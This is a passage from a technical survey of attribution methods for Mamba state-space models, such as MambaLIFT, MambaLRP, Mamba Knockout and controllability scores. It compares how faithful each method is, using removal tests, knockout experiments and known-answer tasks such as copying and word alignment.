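Kakati and Puhan compared the sum of MambaLIFT's scores with the logit difference from the original model. The median relative error was $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ on VMamba-T and $1.8 \times 10^{-7}$ on the larger VMamba-B, which is about the rounding error of the single-precision arithmetic the models use. When they reran both models in double precision for their audit, the largest relative error at any point they checked was below $2 \times 10^{-15}$.

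MambaLRP had median errors of 0.31 and 0.19 on the same models, but it divides up the whole logit, including the part that comes from biases. MambaLIFT divides up a difference between two runs, in which the biases cancel. The comparison shows that MambaLIFT leaves no unexplained remainder, but not that it gives the right pixels more credit.

### Exact methods that disagree

Kakati and Puhan tested this directly by changing one rule at a time and comparing the new map with the standard one on 1,000 images. All the versions in the next table still add up to the logit difference:

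| Rule they changed | New version | Rank correlation with the standard map |
|---|---|---|
| Writing (three factors) | Two factors first, then the third | 0.995 to 0.997 |
| Writing (three factors) | Step size, then $B$, then input | 0.83 |
| Writing (three factors) | Input, then $B$, then step size | 0.85 |
| Carrying the state | Actual decay instead of the midpoint | 0.94 |
| Carrying the state | Reference decay instead of the midpoint | 0.54 |

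The versions that change one factor after another give each joint effect to the factor that changes last. In the example where the amount written rose from 0.2 to 1.5, changing the step size first gives it 0.8 of the 1.3 increase, and changing it last gives it 1.2. MambaLIFT's value of 1.0 is the average of the two. These versions differ only in how they divide credit within a position, so their effect on the map must arise in earlier layers. They send different amounts of relevance to different channels, which those layers can trace back to different pixels.

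The rules for carrying the state affect positions more directly. In the two-token example, the midpoint gives a split of 3 and 1, the actual decay gives 2 and 2, and the reference decay gives 4 and 0. The reference decay attributes the whole reduction from erasing to the token that caused it, and it changed the maps most.

The joint terms are too large to drop, although dropping them would avoid having to divide them. When Kakati and Puhan kept only the terms in which a single factor changes in the writing step, the scores added up to −0.7% of the logit difference, and the rank correlation with the standard map fell to 0.15.

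The reference matters even more than the rules. Compared with the map from a plain image of the average colour, the maps from other references had these rank correlations:

| Reference | Logit difference to explain | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 8.94 | 1 |
| Black | 8.93 | 0.11 |
| White | 8.98 | 0.22 |
| Slightly blurred image | 5.28 | 0.11 |
| Heavily blurred image | 8.53 | 0.30 |
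| One noise image | 8.95 | 0.26 |
| Average over four noise images | 8.95 | 0.39 |

The black and average-colour references leave almost the same total to explain, but their maps have little in common. This is partly because a pixel's relevance is its multiplier times its difference from the reference, so a black pixel always gets zero relevance when the reference is black, however much the model relies on it.

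For selection, the reference can even change the sign of a token's credit. In the two-token example, we can keep the reference state at 0 but let the reference token at position 2 have a decay factor other than 1:

| Reference decay | Token 1 | Token 2, content | Token 2, decay | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 2 | +0.8 | 4 |

The second token erased some of the state relative to a token that leaves the state unchanged, but preserved some relative to a token that would have erased 90% of it. If the reference token has the same decay factor as the actual one, the result is the frozen split. Freezing the coefficients is therefore equivalent to choosing a reference with no content but the same step sizes and read and write factors as the actual input.

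A neutral reference is harder to choose for a language model than for images, which have some obvious candidates. We could replace "France" with a padding token, a random word or "Germany", and each replacement would produce its own step sizes. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* recommends choosing a reference by asking what we want to measure differences against. With "Germany" as the reference, the attribution explains why the model predicted "Paris" for France rather than for Germany, which is a narrower question than why it predicted "Paris" at all.

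### Does the relevance of a mechanism predict what happens without it?

If selection has a relevance of −1 in some block, we might expect the logit to rise by about 1 when we undo that block's selection. Kakati and Puhan tested this by replacing one mechanism in one block with its values from the reference run, leaving the other computations in place, and measuring the drop in the logit. They then calculated the rank correlation between the drop and the mechanism's relevance:

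| Mechanism | Noise references | Average colour | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Skip | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Selection | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Memory | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Whole scan | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

Relevance gives some information about the effect of removing content, but almost none about the effect of removing selection or memory. The individual coefficients also differed. With noise references, the correlation was 0.25 for the step size and −0.16 for the read factor.

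The mismatch was clearest for memory. On 250 images, the researchers stopped every scan in the network from carrying forward any difference from the reference run. With noise references, MambaLIFT attributed 30% of the logit difference to memory, so the logit should have fallen, but it rose by 29% of the difference. With the average-colour reference, memory's share was 10% and the logit rose by 25%. The logit fell only with the blurred reference, by 15% of the difference, while memory's share was 56%.

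A coding mistake is unlikely to have caused the mismatch between relevance and the effect of the replacement, because the two agreed to within 0.14% when the reference was almost identical to the image. The mismatch appears only for large changes, where joint effects matter. The effect of replacing the whole scan also differed by 0.54 to 0.93 logits from the sum of the effects of replacing content, skip and selection separately.

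The method itself causes some of the mismatch. In the two-token example, the second token's Shapley value is 1 and its removal effect is 0, because the Shapley value also counts what the token adds when the first token is missing. The replacements may also put the network into states it never encountered in training, such as one that combines the step sizes for random noise with the content of a photograph. Even allowing for both points, the selection share does not predict what would happen if a layer stopped selecting. Finding that out requires running the experiment.

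The intervention test compares relevance with effects for whole mechanisms, not individual positions, so a map could still rank pixels well. The test also doesn't show that freezing is better, because MambaLRP assigns no relevance to selection in the recurrence, which leaves no prediction to test.

### Which tokens should pay for erasing?

All of MambaLIFT's results come from image classifiers, and from versions of VMamba that have a single state number per channel and no output gate. Mamba language models have larger states and an output gate. The rules extend easily to larger states because the coordinates don't interact, and the two-factor rule could also divide the gate's product. But Kakati and Puhan leave both cases to future work, so nobody knows how much selection credit would change an attribution for text.

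Frozen coefficients are appealing partly because they are simple. Within the layer, each contribution is the amount that would disappear if we set a token's content to zero and left everything else in place. Users don't have to choose a reference, although the method implicitly uses one. It is also much faster. Explaining VMamba-T took 0.056 seconds with MambaLRP and 2.17 seconds with MambaLIFT using a single reference, although some of that difference comes from MambaLIFT's use of double precision.

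MambaLRP's scores fall sharply without frozen coefficients, which gives a second argument, but it concerns gradients, which are a poor measure of erasing. MambaLIFT measures the whole change, and its maps did about as well as MambaLRP's or slightly better when Kakati and Puhan masked pixels in order of relevance. This suggests that selection credit need not ruin a map, but it doesn't show that selection credit improves one, because the two methods also differ in their references and their treatment of normalization.

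The case for sharing credit is strongest when a token matters mainly because of its effect on other tokens, as with the moneybag or the word "target". Freezing can miss such a token entirely, however careful the rest of the calculation is. In VMamba-T, though, credit for erasing changed the map only moderately. When Kakati and Puhan dropped the part of the step size's credit that comes from changing the decay and kept the part that comes from writing, the resulting map had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the full map. A classifier processing a single photograph may have little need to clear its state, whereas a language model has to handle changes of topic and speaker.

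A single score also loses useful information when a token both writes and erases. The second token in the example scores 1 under the midpoint rule, but so would a token that wrote 1 and erased nothing. Reporting the second token's +2 for content and −1 for selection separately distinguishes the two tokens, and readers can still add the two scores.

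## Cutting token paths and measuring influence on the state

The +2 for content and −1 for selection describe how the second token contributed to one particular state. They don't measure how the model's answer would change without that token's path to the output, just as MambaLIFT's selection and memory scores didn't predict the effect of replacing those mechanisms. To measure that change, researchers cut the path in a running model. Others measure how far each token can move the state, which is a third quantity.

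The three-token example with inputs 4, 1 and −1 and an output of 0 shows how the three measurements differ. All of them hold the coefficients fixed:

| Token | Contribution to the output | Output after cutting its path | Change in the final state per unit of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1 | 0.125 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −2 | +2 | 1 |

Tokens 1 and 2 contribute equally, but the state is four times as sensitive to token 2, because sensitivity does not account for the size of the input.

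Within this layer, cutting a token's path removes exactly its contribution, so the experiment gives no information beyond the decomposition. The effect of a cut can differ from the contribution once later steps process the changed output. If the next step is a SiLU, cutting token 1's path changes the result by −0.27, and cutting token 3's changes it by +1.76. Token 3's effect is more than six times as large as token 1's, although its contribution was twice as large.

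### Early work on facts in Mamba

Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, looked for the places where a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1 model recalls facts. They ran it on a prompt such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", where the answer is basketball, and on the same prompt with Pelé, where it is soccer. They then repeated the Pelé run with one internal vector copied from the Jordan run, a technique called activation patching. The effect of the copied vector is

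$$\text{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{Pelé}}}{p_{\text{Jordan}} - p_{\text{Pelé}}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability of "basketball". A value of 1 means that one vector restores the original probability completely.

The average effect across 400 facts was large at the last token of the subject in early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. The shift came at about layer 46 of 64. The output of the recurrence had large effects only at the end of the prompt, much like the output of attention in GPT models.

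Activation patching locates useful information but doesn't identify the path it took. Sen Sharma and colleagues found it difficult to cut single links between tokens, because the convolution and activation mix neighbouring tokens before the recurrence. Instead, they replaced a token's input to the convolution with an average input, in ten layers at a time. On 700 facts, replacing the subject's input lowered the correct answer's probability most in the early layers and again in layers 43 to 48. Replacing the input of the other tokens, which specify the relation, lowered it by up to 50% in the early and middle layers.

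This is less selective than cutting a link because it blocks the token's information from every later position. In Mamba-1, it also changes the step sizes and the read and write factors, so the damage could come from the lost content, a change in what is erased from the state, or both.

### Mamba Knockout

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, cut individual links by editing the implicit attention matrix. They adapted attention knockout, which *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) applied to transformers. To stop position $i$ from receiving information from a set of source tokens $S$, they set the corresponding weights to zero:

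$$y_i^{\text{cut}} = y_i - \sum_{j \in S} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j$$

The fast algorithm for Mamba-2 never builds the table of weights, so the layer was rewritten to compute it explicitly. Changing the state of an ordinary recurrence couldn't cut a token's path to just one position, because removing the token from the state would also remove its influence on every later position.

In the first layer with a cut, the other weights, the gate and the values from the convolution stay the same. The source tokens also still affect the decay of older content. In the next layer, the vector at position $i$ is different, so the model computes a new step size, new read and write factors and a new gate there. The new step size and read factor change the weight of every earlier token at position $i$. Endy and colleagues always cut links into the last token of the prompt, so the change can't affect any later position,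 and the earlier positions don't change.

The experiments used 672 facts from CounterFact, such as who owns Beats Music, that all the models in the main comparison completed correctly. Each experiment cut the links within a window of nine consecutive layers, moved the window through the network, and recorded the relative change in the correct token's probability. The main comparison covered Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 in sizes from 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, Falcon-Mamba-7B, and three sizes of GPT-2. Further tests used Llama 3 and Mistral.

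| Links cut into the last token | Mamba models | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| From the subject | Clear drop in the later middle layers | The same |
| From the relation | Matter mainly in later layers | Matter most in early layers |
| From the first token | Little effect | Large effect |
| From the last token itself | In Mamba-1, a drop and then a sharp rise; little effect in Mamba-2 | Little effect |

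The subject result is the most convincing because it appears in every model. In the Mamba models, it is strongest about 70% of the way through the network, which matches layers 43 to 48 in Sen Sharma and colleagues' cruder experiment. The small effect of the first token suggests that its large weights in Falcon-Mamba's deep layers matter little for these facts.

When Endy and colleagues cut the last token's link to itself in the last nine layers of Mamba-1, the correct token's probability strangely rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. Cutting the link in the final layer alone had the same effect. They leave the explanation to future work. If the link contributes negatively to the correct logit, cutting it could produce some increase. But the model never had to work without this link in training, so its behaviour after the cut may be poor evidence of the link's normal role.

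Whether the other patterns are "transformer-like" also depends on which transformer they are compared with. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more to recall than feed-forward layers at the last subject token, unlike in the GPT models studied earlier.

Endy and colleagues then cut the subject's links in only some channels. Cutting them in the third of channels with the slowest decay had almost the same effect as cutting them in all channels, while cutting them in the third with the fastest decay had little or no effect. The survival factor partly explains this, because a fast-decaying channel retains little of a subject that appeared many tokens earlier. They don't report the effect of cutting the links in the middle third alone.

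### Information that gets around the cut

A cut may miss information that has already reached other positions, so a token can be important even if cutting its path causes only a small drop. For example, the word after the subject can pick up the subject's content in layer 10 and pass it to the last token in layer 40, even if the direct link from the subject to the last token is cut in layer 40. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations* describes this limitation for transformers.

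Mamba has an additional route through its convolution, which Endy and colleagues left intact. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) studied associative recall, a task in which a model sees pairs of items and must produce the second item of a pair when the first reappears. Mamba solved the task by induction, which means finding the earlier occurrence and copying what followed it. Causal interventions showed that the short convolutions carried out this induction, not the recurrence. Setting $\alpha_{ij}$ to zero would leave that mechanism in place.

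Larger windows produce larger effects but make it harder to tell which layer is responsible. A nine-layer window covers 37.5% of the layers in the smallest Mamba models, and Endy and colleagues found that smaller models look more like larger ones when the window is smaller.

### How far an input can move the state

State space models come from control theory, a branch of engineering with its own measure of influence. A system is controllable if suitable inputs can steer its state to any value, and observable if we can work out the state from the outputs. *X-VMAMBA* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) used these ideas to score the patches of an image.

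Mabrok and Zafari first computed a patch's effect on the final state by multiplying the size of its write factor by all the later decay factors. The maps highlighted the corners of the image, where the scans begin and end. They treat this as an artefact, since the classifier averages the outputs at all positions and doesn't read the final state. The decay itself is real, though, and is the same survival factor as in the implicit attention matrix.

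Their Jacobian score instead adds up the patch's effect on every output from its own position onward. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. With the coefficients fixed, the score for one channel is

$$S_j = \sum_{i=j}^{L} |\alpha_{ij}|$$

which is a column of the implicit attention matrix, with signs removed. (The printed formula in the paper leaves out one decay factor from each later term because it mixes two ways of numbering the states.) An attribution for a particular output uses a row instead. The Jacobian score also omits the input, and it counts a token's effects on all later outputs, whether or not the prediction depends on them.

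The Gramian score is faster. In a system with constant coefficients, the controllability Gramian measures how strongly inputs can drive the state in each direction. Computing it usually requires solving a matrix equation, but if $\bar{A}$ is diagonal, each state coordinate can be treated separately. For a coordinate with write factor $b$ and decay factor $a$, the Gramian is a geometric series:

$$W = b^2\left(1 + a^2 + a^4 + \dots\right) = \frac{b^2}{1 - a^2}$$

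Mabrok and Zafari multiply this by the squared read factor, sum over the state coordinates and average over the channels. The calculation takes only a few multiplications and divisions per token, with no pass through the later tokens.

This shortcut assumes that the coefficients at one position apply at every later position, which isn't true of a selective layer. In the three-token example, token 2 has a write factor of 2 and a decay factor of 0.5, so the series starts with 4 and 1. But the 0.5 shrinks the content already in the state, and token 2's own content shrinks by token 3's factor of 0.25, so the correct values are 4 and 0.25. The read factor has a similar problem, because later outputs use their own read factors, not token 2's.

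### From the state to the output

An input can change the state a lot without changing the prediction, because the layer may not read the coordinate that changed, the gate may shut off the channel, or later layers may not use the result. Mabrok and Zafari call their approach faithful by construction if it also accounts for observability. Their scores include the read factor but not the gate or anything after it, and the resulting map is the same for every class. Mabrok and Zafari acknowledge that they score each layer separately and leave out the nonlinear steps between layers.

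Their evidence is mostly visual. On mammograms and images of skin lesions and blood cells, the Jacobian maps became more concentrated in deeper layers, often around regions that interest doctors. They didn't report results for the Gramian score.

In *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model*, Mabrok and Zafari (2025) applied the Jacobian score to three Mamba language models. The average score was higher in larger models, and 6 to 11 times as high in late layers as in early ones. They interpret the score as a proxy for model capacity, but its scale is partly arbitrary, like that of the weights in a Mamba rollout.

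The abstract also reports a strong recency bias, but the results section reports higher scores for early prompt tokens than for later, generated ones. Summing over outputs tends to raise the scores of early tokens, since the first of 100 tokens can affect 100 outputs and the last only one. The published algorithm also uses the write factor before the layer multiplies it by the step size, so a token gets no extra score when a large step size makes the layer write it more strongly.

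Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, tested how well different measures of activity in the state predict effects on the output. The study splits each channel's output exactly among its state coordinates and then removes half of them. In a 130-million-parameter Mamba-1 model, the choice of which half to keep made a large difference to perplexity:

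| State coordinates kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| All | 12.4 |
| Half, by measured effect on the layer's output | 14.2 |
| Half, by a Gramian-based score | 14.5 |
| Half, by step-size activity | 52.5 |
| Half, at random | 127 |

The Gramian-based score combines measurements of writing and reading, and it did nearly as well as measuring the output directly. Step-size activity did far worse, partly because all the coordinates in a channel share one step size, so it is a poor guide to which ones matter. These results rank coordinates, not tokens, so they don't directly test Mabrok and Zafari's maps. But the best coordinates also changed with the text. In the most affected layers, a fixed selection had about twice the error of one chosen for each text, so average sensitivity can be misleading about a particular output.

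### The state sink

Many transformers give a large share of their attention to the first token, even when it carries little information. This pattern, called an attention sink, arises because softmax weights must add up to one. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied a counterpart in Mamba that they call the state sink, in which step sizes are unusually large at boundary tokens, such as newlines and the marker that begins a text. The state sink comes from Mamba's selection mechanism instead.

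To locate the sink in Mamba-2, Jiang and Zhang compared each head's activity on boundary tokens and ordinary tokens. They measured activity by the value that softplus turns into the step size. They classed a head as a specialist if it responded strongly to the start marker but not to newlines, punctuation or spaces. About 5% of the heads in a 2.7-billion-parameter model were specialists.

Jiang and Zhang then silenced the specialists' output and measured the increase in the model's loss on the eight tokens after the start marker. To check that the increase didn't come simply from losing that many heads, they also silenced 30 random sets of the same size. Silencing the specialists raised the loss by 1.84 nats more than silencing the random sets on Wikipedia text, and by 2.26 nats more on a second collection. An increase of one nat means that the probability of the correct token falls, on average,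 to about 37% of its previous value.

By the usual standard, this would identify the circuit responsible for the sink. But Jiang and Zhang also selected heads in a simpler way, by taking those with the highest activation. The two sets shared only 13 of 254 heads in the larger model, and silencing the second set did at least as much damage. To find out whether the shared heads explained everything, they also silenced only the heads that were unique to each set:

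| Model and tokens scored | Specialists | Highest activation | Specialists, unshared | Highest activation, unshared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, after the start marker | +0.81 | +3.22 | −1.11 | +2.01 |
| 1.3B, newlines | +1.76 | +8.24 | −1.29 | +3.53 |
| 2.7B, after the start marker | +1.70 | +2.40 | +0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, newlines | +6.79 | +7.34 | +6.58 | +1.68 |

Each value is the damage, in nats, beyond that caused by random sets, so a negative value means the heads mattered less than random ones. In every row, at least one group of unshared heads has a clear effect. The shared heads still matter a great deal, and in the third row they account for nearly all the damage from the highest-activation set. The last row is the strongest evidence for two separate circuits, because both unshared groups do damage there.

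Jiang and Zhang found the specialist heads through their step sizes, but the step sizes themselves mattered little. Removing the input-dependent part of the step sizes, or setting the step sizes to their median, changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the same heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. In these heads, a large step size was a useful sign of importance but not the main reason for it. Step sizes do matter in some cases, as the phone-book experiment showed.

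Silencing the specialists also impaired retrieval, a task unrelated to boundaries. Jiang and Zhang hid a fact in 1,024 tokens of text and counted a trial as successful if the model gave the answer a high enough probability. Silencing the specialists reduced successes from 30 out of 30 to zero in both Mamba-2 2.7B and Mamba-1 2.8B. In Mamba-2, silencing other heads with large step-size activity left retrieval almost intact. In Mamba-1, where the units are channels, silencing an equally active set of other channels also reduced successes to zero.

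### Reading one path as the cause

Suppose two paths each add 5 to a logit, and the model gives the right answer if the total is at least 10. Cutting either path changes the answer, so a knockout test would show that both matter, even though neither is sufficient alone. If the answer needs a total of only 5, each path still contributes 5, but cutting either one alone has no effect, and we might wrongly conclude that neither matters. We would have to cut both to see that the answer depends on them.

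Editing experiments are similarly ambiguous. Sen Sharma and colleagues could insert a false fact by changing any one of three projection matrices, in many layers. A successful edit therefore shows that a matrix can control the answer, not that the model originally stored the fact there.

Mamba Knockout gives good evidence that factual recall depends on links from the subject to the last token, because the effect appears in several architectures and at a consistent depth. It gives weaker evidence about which channels carry the fact. Jiang and Zhang recommend choosing a second set of parts by a different method, then removing only the parts that the two sets don't share. For Mamba Knockout, the second set could be the channels that contribute most to the correct logit. If cutting only the slow-decaying channels outside that set still lowered the correct token's probability, the answer would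 also depend on channels with smaller contributions.

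## Testing whether the attributions find the tokens that matter

A knockout experiment tests whether one link matters, but an attribution scores every token in the input. Researchers have tested these scores in two ways. In a removal test, they remove tokens or pixels in order of score and track the model's output. In a known-answer test, they pick a task whose relevant tokens they already know, such as copying a string, and check whether those tokens get the highest scores.

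A removal test assumes that the model's behaviour on an input with tokens removed shows which tokens it used in the full input. In a known-answer test, the assumption is that the model solves the task the way the task's designers expect. A bad result on either test can therefore mean that the attribution is wrong or that the test's assumption is false.

### Removing tokens in order of their scores

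Suppose a film review has four words and a logit of 4 for the class that the model predicts. One word adds 3 to the logit, another adds 1, and the other two add nothing. We remove the words one by one, first from the highest score down and then from the lowest score up, and average the five logits in each run:

| Ranking | Highest score first | Lowest score first | Difference in averages |
|---|---|---|---|
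| Correct | 4, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 4, 3, 0 | 2.0 |
| Top two words swapped | 4, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 4, 1, 0 | 1.2 |
| Reversed | 4, 4, 4, 3, 0 | 4, 1, 0, 0, 0 | −2.0 |

A good ranking makes the logit fall quickly in the first run and slowly in the second. Kakati and Puhan use the same score as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did when they switched off their rules one at a time:

$$\Delta A = A_{\text{lowest first}} - A_{\text{highest first}}$$

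A removal test depends only on the order of the scores, so scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0 get the same result as scores of 50, 49, 0 and 0. The test therefore can't show whether one token contributed three times as much as another.

Redundancy can hide a path in a knockout test, and removing tokens cumulatively helps with this. If either of two words is enough to keep the logit at 4, a ranking that puts both at the top still scores well, because the logit drops sharply once both are removed.

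Researchers can also run the test in reverse, starting with everything masked and restoring the highest-scoring tokens first. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report these insertion scores to complement the removal scores, but the second test adds little independent evidence. Restoring the best-ranked tokens first produces the same partly masked inputs as removing the worst-ranked first, in the opposite order, so the results are almost identical. On film reviews with a 130-million-parameter Mamba, MambaLRP scored 1.98 for removal and 2.04 for insertion.

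The replacement for a removed token also matters, especially in Mamba, where a mask or grey patch gets its own step size and may erase more or less of the state than the original token did. The noisy pixels in Wang and colleagues' experiment may have had this effect. A removal test measures this change in erasure together with the loss of the original content, whereas a method with frozen coefficients scores only the content. None of the removal tests below separates the two effects.

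### What the removal tests found

Wolf and colleagues compared their table for the whole block with Ali and colleagues' table for the recurrence alone. They fed each table into three explanation methods, and did the same with a vision transformer's attention matrices. They then masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs and measured the area under the model's accuracy curve. In each cell below, the first number comes from masking the most relevant pixels first (lower is better), and the second from masking the least relevant first (higher is better).

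| Explanation method | Mamba, recurrence only | Mamba, whole block | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 17.27 / 34.03 | 13.26 / 47.71 | 20.69 / 40.77 |
| Rollout | 18.81 / 41.86 | 12.83 / 50.04 | 20.59 / 43.53 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 16.62 / 39.63 | 11.35 / 51.31 | 15.35 / 48.09 |

The whole-block table does better than the older one in all six comparisons, which are fair because both tables explain the same model. The transformer column is harder to interpret, since a different model may lose accuracy at a different rate under the same masking, however good its explanation is.

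Part of the improvement could again come from the convolution's smoothing. Masking the solid regions that a smoother map picks out may do more damage than masking the same number of scattered pixels, whose neighbours still carry much of the same information. This is an inference, and blurring the older map before ranking the pixels would be a simple test.

The differences on text are smaller. Wolf and colleagues tested two Mamba language models without fine-tuning on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The models' activation scores were 0.934 and 0.939, compared with 0.915 and 0.918 for the older table. The caption and column heading are inconsistent about whether higher is better, but Wolf and colleagues treat the increase as an improvement in their discussion.

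Rezaei Jafari and colleagues covered more methods. They fine-tuned Mamba models with 130 million and 1.4 billion parameters on four text classification datasets and tracked the logit of the predicted class. The next table gives $\Delta A$ for two of the datasets, film reviews and short biographies of medical workers:

| Method | Reviews, 130M | Reviews, 1.4B | Biographies, 130M | Biographies, 1.4B |
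|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.01 | −0.11 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Gradient times input | 0.08 | −0.11 | 0.20 | −0.63 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.38 | −0.38 | 1.66 | −2.30 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.86 | 0.22 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Rollout | 0.66 | 0.43 | 2.23 | 1.08 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 1.19 | 0.63 | 3.13 | 3.01 |
| LRP without the Mamba rules | 0.88 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 3.46 |
| MambaLRP | 1.98 | 1.25 | 3.91 | 4.23 |

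MambaLRP came first in all eight combinations of dataset and model size. The results for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, show why a single test isn't enough. On film reviews, SmoothGrad beat both attention-based methods with the small model but did worse than a random ranking with the large one. MambaLRP's lead also varied. On a dataset of emotional tweets with the large model, it scored 5.40, while LRP without the Mamba-specific rules scored 5.20.

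The attention-based baselines are not the strongest available. Code for Ali and colleagues' methods existed only for images, so Rezaei Jafari and colleagues wrote their own version for text. It uses the table for the recurrence alone. They didn't test Wolf and colleagues' fuller table, which might have narrowed the gap.

Two versions of the MambaLRP paper report different ImageNet scores for the method, 1.88 and 4.72, but the same film-review score. The version with 1.88 reports 0.79 for the best attention-based method. Absolute scores evidently depend on the details of the set-up, so we should compare methods only within one experiment. Wolf and colleagues' numbers are on a different scale because they measure accuracy rather than a logit.

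### MambaLIFT and the choice of replacement

MambaLRP also did well in a test by other researchers. Kakati and Puhan tuned their method, MambaLIFT, on one set of 1,000 images and then evaluated it on another 1,000. They replaced 10% of the pixels at a time with the average colour:

| Method | VMamba-T | VMamba-B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| Integrated gradients, average-colour reference | 0.42 | 0.49 |
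| SmoothGrad | 1.36 | 1.07 |
| Integrated gradients, noise references | 2.54 | 2.68 |
| MambaLRP | 3.88 | 3.72 |
| MambaLIFT | 4.16 | 3.81 |

MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP is statistically clear for both models but small compared with its lead over the other methods. On VMamba-B, the larger model, the lead comes entirely from finding the most relevant pixels. MambaLIFT was slightly worse than MambaLRP at finding the least relevant ones.

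When Kakati and Puhan blurred the pixels instead of replacing them with the average colour, most of the lead disappeared. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.003 to 0.118 on VMamba-T and −0.029 to 0.087 on VMamba-B, so the two methods were equivalent on the larger model by their own criterion. They had chosen the settings for both methods by their scores with average-colour replacement, which may be one reason the lead was larger in that test.

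The tuning results also help to explain where the lead comes from. MambaLIFT differs from MambaLRP mainly in crediting tokens for selection, but both apply the γ-rule to convolutions. On the tuning images for VMamba-T, the value of γ had a far larger effect than the choice of method:

| γ | MambaLIFT, noise references | MambaLIFT, average-colour reference | MambaLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.79 | 2.05 | 1.89 |
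| 0.15 | 4.10 | 3.75 | 3.79 |
| 0.25 | 4.07 | 3.82 | 3.85 |

Raising γ from 0 to 0.15 doubled MambaLRP's score. With γ above zero and an average-colour reference, MambaLIFT did no better than MambaLRP, even though it still assigned credit for selection. MambaLIFT's lead when γ is above zero therefore depends on the noise references, and the scores provide little evidence that selection credit improves the ranking of pixels.

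Kakati and Puhan also ranked pixels by the absolute value of their relevance. A pixel with a relevance of −5 therefore ranks ahead of one with +3, although removing the −5 pixel should raise the logit. The test checks whether a method finds pixels that matter, but not directly whether it gets their signs right.

### Copying a string

Pitorro and Treviso tested attributions on a task where the input tokens that matter are known. They trained small Mamba models, with eight layers and 13 million parameters, to read a string of 50 tokens and repeat it after a separator. The strings are random, so knowledge of language can't help the model guess the next token, and it can copy the string correctly only by using information from the original.

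They drew the correct answer as a grid, with a row for each copied token and a column for each source token, and marked the diagonal and its two neighbours as relevant. Including the neighbours allows for a shift of one position, and the maps did show that the trained models used a diagonal slightly off the main one. They scored each method mainly by area under the curve (AUC) and average precision. AUC is the chance that a relevant pair of tokens outranks an irrelevant one, so random scores get 0.5. Average precision depends more on the top of the ranking and reaches 1 if every relevant pair ranks above every irrelevant one.

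| Method | Mamba-1 AUC | Mamba-1 precision | Mamba-2 AUC | Mamba-2 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit attention matrix | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| MambaLRP | 0.40 | 0.22 | – | – |
| LATIM, norm | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| LATIM, ALTI | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| LATIM, ALTI-Logit | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

On Mamba-2, LATIM's norm raises average precision from 0.49 to 0.86. The gain on Mamba-1 is much smaller, from 0.36 to 0.41 with the norm and to 0.47 with ALTI. MambaLRP does worst on every measure in the table, and its AUC is below chance. Pitorro and Treviso tested it only on Mamba-1 because its rules don't cover Mamba-2.

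The answer key is imperfect. The model's vocabulary has 32 entries, so a string of 50 tokens must repeat some of them. The model may use another copy of the same token while locating its place in the string. A faithful map would show this, but the test would count it as an error. If the test includes the tokens copied so far, it would also count attribution to them as an error, even though the model may need them to track its position.

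### Aligning words in translations

Translation is a more natural test with a known answer, because most words in a translation correspond to words in the source sentence. Pitorro and Treviso fine-tuned Mamba models to translate into English. For each attribution method, they treated the source words with high scores as the predicted matches for a translated word. The alignment error rate is 0 if these predictions match the reference alignment perfectly.

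For one set of German sentences, people had marked the corresponding words. For the other German and French sentences, the reference came from AwesomeAlign, an automatic alignment tool, so those results measure agreement with another model. The scores for Mamba-1 were:

| Method | German, human reference, 130M | German, human reference, 370M | German, automatic, 370M | French, automatic, 370M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
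| MambaLRP, all layers | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| LATIM with ALTI-Logit, all layers | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Implicit attention matrix, best layer | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| LATIM with norm, best layer | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

LATIM's norm again beats the implicit attention matrix by a wide margin. But among the methods that combine all layers, MambaLRP does better than LATIM in every comparison on Mamba-1. The difference is large with human references and small with automatic ones.

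Word alignment is a less reliable ground truth than copying. A model producing "support" after "if we could" can rely partly on the English words it has already written, and a faithful map would then give those words some credit. Good alignment shows that a method finds the source word, but some alignment errors may reflect how the model works.

### Why MambaLRP's results conflict

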